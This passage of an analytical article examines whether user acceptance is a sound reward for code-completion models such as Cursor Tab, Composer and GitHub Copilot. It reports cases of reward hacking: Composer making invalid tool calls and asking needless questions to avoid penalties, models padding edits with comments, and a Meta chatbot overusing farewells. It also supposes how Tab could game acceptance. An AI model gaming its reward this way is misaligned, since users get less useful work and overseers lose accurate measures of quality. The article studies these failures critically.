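Acceptance rates from different products are even harder to compare. Chen and colleagues report "effective acceptance rates" of 51.55% for predicted locations and 43.44% for edits for Ant Group's tool, which more than 20,000 developers use. These are the ordinary acceptance rates multiplied by 1.84, the average number of lines a developer accepted at a time. The ordinary rates are about 28.0% and 23.6%, much closer to the 24.22% for Cursor in the TRACE test.

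The adjusted number is the average number of lines accepted per suggestion shown, so it could exceed 100%. For example, an ordinary rate of 60% would become 110%. The adjustment makes even less sense for locations, because a jump to another line doesn't add any code. Chen and colleagues adjusted the number because they considered direct comparisons of acceptance rates misleading. Some tools produce many edits from one written request, while theirs offers edits one at a time without being asked, which gives people many more chances to decline. Even the unadjusted 23.6% is close to Cursor's 24.22% only by coincidence, since Ant Group counted its developers' decisions and the TRACE researchers counted matches with old commits.

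### Complaints from users

Cursor's forum has many complaints that Tab has become worse. In *Cursor Tab has gotten a lot worse?*, which probably dates from the months after Fusion's release, someone who had been a user for nearly a year wrote that Tab had started to duplicate nearby lines and ignore the surrounding code. The user had turned it off, and would have preferred a slower model that made fewer but better suggestions. Several people agreed, although some of them were complaining about Cursor's chat. The thread is evidence that these users were unhappy, but it doesn't show how common their experience was, because people who notice no change rarely post about it.

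In November 2025, Vadim-Kul reported in *Cursor Tab started working worse* that suggestions failed to appear at least four times out of five. The suggestions came back after the user turned on a VPN and switched the editor to an older network protocol, so the cause was probably the network connection. Two months earlier, Anysphere had released a model that made fewer suggestions, so the problem could easily be blamed on the model.

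Two complaints from 2026 concern Dart, a programming language used mostly for mobile apps. A user in *Tab completion has gotten worse* reported many bad suggestions while restructuring Dart code, and another in *Cursor going full vibe coding* found Tab worse in Dart even within a single file. Staff told the second user that they saw no recent regression, but that quality could vary by language depending on the data. Two reports are too few to establish that Tab declined in Dart, but the September figures can't rule it out, because they average over all languages and gains in a common language such as Python could hide a decline in a rarer one.

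## Is acceptance by users a good thing to optimise?

Acceptance is a practical training signal because Tab users accept or reject edits within seconds, during real work, and Anysphere doesn't have to pay anyone to label them. Users' responses also show when they wanted no edit. In a 2025 post on next edit suggestions, GitHub said it first trained a model on pull requests, the finished changes that programmers submit for review. Pull requests omit abandoned and half-finished edits and contain almost no cases where the right action was to do nothing. The model did worse than an ordinary language model, so GitHub recorded editing sessions from volunteers inside the company.

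Some evidence also suggests that direct feedback works better than a model of it. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), about a video recommendation system, compares training on a reward model's scores with training on viewers' own behaviour. In live tests, watch time rose 0.61% with viewers' feedback and 0.54% with the reward model. The developers also argue that direct feedback reduces reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in a way that doesn't serve its purpose. But watch time is only a rough guide to what viewers value.

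### What an acceptance leaves out

A programmer usually presses Tab before running the code, so an acceptance reflects a first impression. *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), a study of Amazon's completion tool, found that 39% to 66% of accepted lines were unchanged at the end of each of three programming tasks. Some of the other lines may have been useful starting points, but a reward based only on acceptance counts them all as complete successes.

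Counting edits that users accept but soon delete as rejections can reverse what a model learns. With the example reward from Anysphere's post (0.75 for an acceptance, −0.25 for a rejection), an edit that users accept 40% of the time earns 0.15 on average. If users soon delete half of what they accept, and those cases count as rejections, the average falls to −0.05 and the model learns to show nothing.

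Rejections are unreliable too. In pilot studies for *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), rejections within 0.3 seconds were consistently "blind dismissals", too quick to be judgements of the code. Large samples average out random noise but not this kind of bias. If users blindly dismiss 10% of suggestions, an edit that 27% of attentive users would accept has a recorded acceptance rate of 24.3%, just below the example's 25% threshold. De Moor and colleagues also point out that a rejected suggestion can help, for instance by reminding a programmer of a function's name while getting its arguments wrong.

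Whether a suggestion is accepted depends partly on who sees it. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to come from developers and projects with higher past acceptance. A model that can't distinguish these users will learn a compromise between them.

A further problem is a bias towards short suggestions. Suppose each line that Tab predicts has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, and users accept a suggestion only if every line is right. The example reward then gives these results:

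| Lines suggested | Chance of acceptance | Average reward | Average lines accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 51% | 0.26 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.08 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 11% | −0.14 | 1.07 |

The reward is highest for a single line, although a five-line suggestion would give the programmer twice as much code on average. Anysphere's unpublished production reward, which accounts for size, may correct this bias.

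### Counting the code that users keep

GitHub encountered this bias when it optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. It later concluded that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company therefore added other measures, including accepted-and-retained characters, the amount of text that users accept and don't soon remove. A new completion model in 2025 raised this measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

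An early reinforcement learning run for that model favoured long completions too strongly and produced too many comments. GitHub called this reward hacking and responded by penalising unnecessary comments. It doesn't say exactly what reward the run used, but counting retained characters would not have prevented the problem, because a harmless comment adds to the total unless someone deletes it.

Windsurf, which Cognition owns, changed its target in February 2026. Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2* argues that an accept rate can be too high, because a company can raise it by showing only the most obvious edits. Cognition tried to make each prediction more useful while keeping the accept rate and the frequency of predictions constant. The new model's predictions were 54% longer on average, measured in characters. With the accept rate and frequency constant, this increase is easier to interpret than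 an accept rate that rises while suggestions become rarer. However, Cognition does not report how much of the accepted code users kept.

The company also found that some customers called a model "too aggressive" while others called the same model "not bold enough", so it lets users choose how bold the suggestions should be.

GitHub's own eagerness setting followed in October 2026. Steenhoek and Abdullaev define eagerness as how often the model makes suggestions and how large they are, and measure both by the number of characters changed. To train the low and high settings, GitHub collected good responses from several versions of the model and sorted them by that number. In a demonstration of writing a Python class, low eagerness produces five small suggestions and high eagerness produces three larger ones.

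### Microsoft's alternative: a language model as grader

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, which Microsoft published in November 2026, is the fullest public account of training a next-edit model without live users in the loop. The resulting model is available to paying Copilot users, according to VS Code's *Technical report on the unified GitHub Copilot inline suggestions model* (2026). Whether a response passes the grader during training depends on the situation:

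- If the training example calls for no edit, an empty response passes and any edit fails.
- If the example calls for an edit and the model returns nothing, a language model judges whether staying silent was acceptable.
- If the model returns an edit where one was called for, the judge scores its quality from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.8 passes.

Fixed rules can fail a response outright, for example if the edit stops the code from compiling. A grader with such rules can reject a plausible mistake that a busy programmer would accept. Users still influence the grading indirectly, because Microsoft's teams revised the judge's instructions over 24 rounds so that it agreed better with signals such as past acceptances and dismissals.

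The judge didn't prevent reward hacking either. Microsoft's teams tried a bonus for responses with several edits, so that users could accept one after another without waiting. Some models were rewarded for adding pointless edits, such as trivial comments. Nine models trained with the bonus had a median estimated acceptance rate of 30.7% in offline tests, compared with 34.4% for nine trained without it. The teams removed the bonus, although the two groups differed in other ways that could also explain the gap.

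Their A/B tests show how much an acceptance count can miss. When the unified model replaced two older ones with no other changes, the number of suggestions accepted per user rose 2.9%, well within the margin of error. But users kept 13.3% fewer accepted characters after 30 seconds and dismissed 12.2% more suggestions. The drop in retained characters could mean users deleted more code or the accepted suggestions were shorter. After seeing a similar drop in an earlier test, the teams suspected that users were accepting promising but incomplete suggestions and then rewriting them.

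In the final version, which also included four changes to the editor, dismissals per user were 10.06% lower than with the older models. The p-value was 0.045, just under the usual limit of 0.05. But the teams tested 12 measures, and if those were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 46%. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0042, so the result is not significant after correction.

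The evidence is much stronger for the change that stopped the editor from repeating ignored suggestions. It cut dismissals by 22.40%, with no significant change in acceptances. With Anysphere's method, it is also hard to tell whether the model or the editor is to blame for a dismissal. If a flaw in the editor makes users dismiss good edits, training on their responses will push the model to stop suggesting those edits.

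The grader approach can also produce gains like Tab's. In November 2025, GitHub released a next-edit model trained with a language-model grader. In A/B tests, it showed suggestions 24.5% less often than the model it replaced, and its acceptance rate was 26.5% higher. Anysphere reported 21% and 28% for Tab. GitHub had also improved the training data and shortened the prompts, so reinforcement learning was not the only cause. Still, a company can evidently get gains of this size without retraining its model on live acceptances every two hours.

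### How Composer gamed its reward

In March 2026 Cursor announced that it was using a similar method for Composer, its agent model. Developers usually train agents in simulated programming environments, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Cursor instead collects billions of tokens from real sessions with the current model, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. The cycle takes about five hours.

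In A/B tests, edits by Composer 1.5 persisted in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Persistence is a better sign of usefulness than immediate acceptance. The gains are modest, though, and Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Latency also fell by 10.3%, and the faster responses may have prevented some of the dissatisfied messages.

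Cursor also described two ways in which Composer learned to avoid penalties. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call, so those examples could never receive a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Policy gradient training can produce this behaviour without any planning by the model, because penalising real attempts at hard tasks makes them less likely and the alternatives, including invalid calls, more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the examples with invalid calls and counting them as failures.

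The second came from a reward based partly on the edits that Composer made. Clarifying questions are sensible when a request is ambiguous, but Composer began asking them to avoid risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The reward never discouraged further questions, so the share of responses containing edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, though it doesn't say how.

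### Do real users expose such tricks?

Cursor acknowledges that training on live users increases the risk of reward hacking, because every step in collecting and scoring their responses gives the model another thing to exploit. But it argues that hacks are also easier to catch, because people trying to get work done will object to them, while a simulation would just give the model a higher score. Jackson and colleagues write that each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

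This holds only if users notice the fault and their displeasure affects the reward or reaches someone at the company. Composer's broken tool calls must have frustrated people, but the training data left those cases out. Cursor says monitoring revealed the excess of questions, but its staff still had to recognise the pattern and fix the reward.

Meta's experience is a clearer counterexample. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot to earn more heart-shaped "Love" reactions. They randomly assigned users to one of three versions. The version trained with the most weight on these reactions received 28% more of them than the baseline. It also overused farewells, with "bye" in 2.8% of its responses compared with 0.72% for the baseline, and sometimes ended conversations for no reason. Its helpfulness score in separate tests fell by 16%.

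The model had picked up a real pattern, since messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. Meta used a reward model trained on past reactions, whereas Cursor retrains its model live. But real users gave the flawed version more hearts overall, so the total count of reactions did not reveal the fault. The researchers found it by reading the responses.

Users can fail to notice changes in coding tools too. In a week when Microsoft's teams had replaced the model and changed the editor, they surveyed about 200 of the most active users. Of the 25 who replied, 22 noticed no difference in quality. The sample is small and self-selected, but these were frequent users who had been asked to look back for a change.

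### Could Tab's model do the same?

Nobody appears to have published a case of reward hacking in Tab. Neither of Composer's reward hacks is possible in Tab, because it doesn't call tools or ask questions. Most of its edits are short enough to read before accepting, and each user response applies to a single suggestion.

Tab can always avoid a penalty by showing nothing, but it then misses the reward for edits users would have accepted. Suppose Tab has ten possible edits with a 95% chance of acceptance and 40 with a 40% chance. Showing only the first ten gives an accept rate of 95% and a total reward of 7. Showing all 50 lowers the accept rate to 51% but raises the total reward to 13. Showing too few edits would therefore raise the published accept rate but lower the reward. The danger is greater if the model wrongly stops showing some edits, because it can't learn from edits it never shows.

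Tab could get more reward by splitting an edit into several suggestions. Under the example reward, the five-line suggestion in the earlier table gets 0.08 on average. If Tab offered the lines one at a time and stopped at the first rejection, the average total would be 1.85. The programmer might have to read and accept five suggestions instead of one, and would see less of the change at once. The founders used to compete over how many times they could get someone to press Tab, which would also have encouraged splitting. Rewarding larger edits reduces this incentive but can encourage padding, as with GitHub's surplus comments.

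Because users accept or reject edits immediately, optimising for acceptance also favours edits that look right. A suggestion that uses the wrong variable may read well and fail only when the program runs. Participants in the TRACE study became less careful after a few correct predictions, so users may accept later mistakes from a model that handles easy edits well. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes how a chatbot can also improve its score by leading people to submit prompts it already handles well. Programmers could similarly come to write more repetitive code that Tab predicts easily, which would raise the accept rate without any improvement in the model.

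Anysphere could catch some of these failures by waiting to see whether users keep the code they accept. A five-minute delay, the longer of the two periods Microsoft uses, would add little to a training cycle of an hour and a half or more. But this check would miss bugs that surface days later, and it would still count a needless comment as a success if nobody deleted it.
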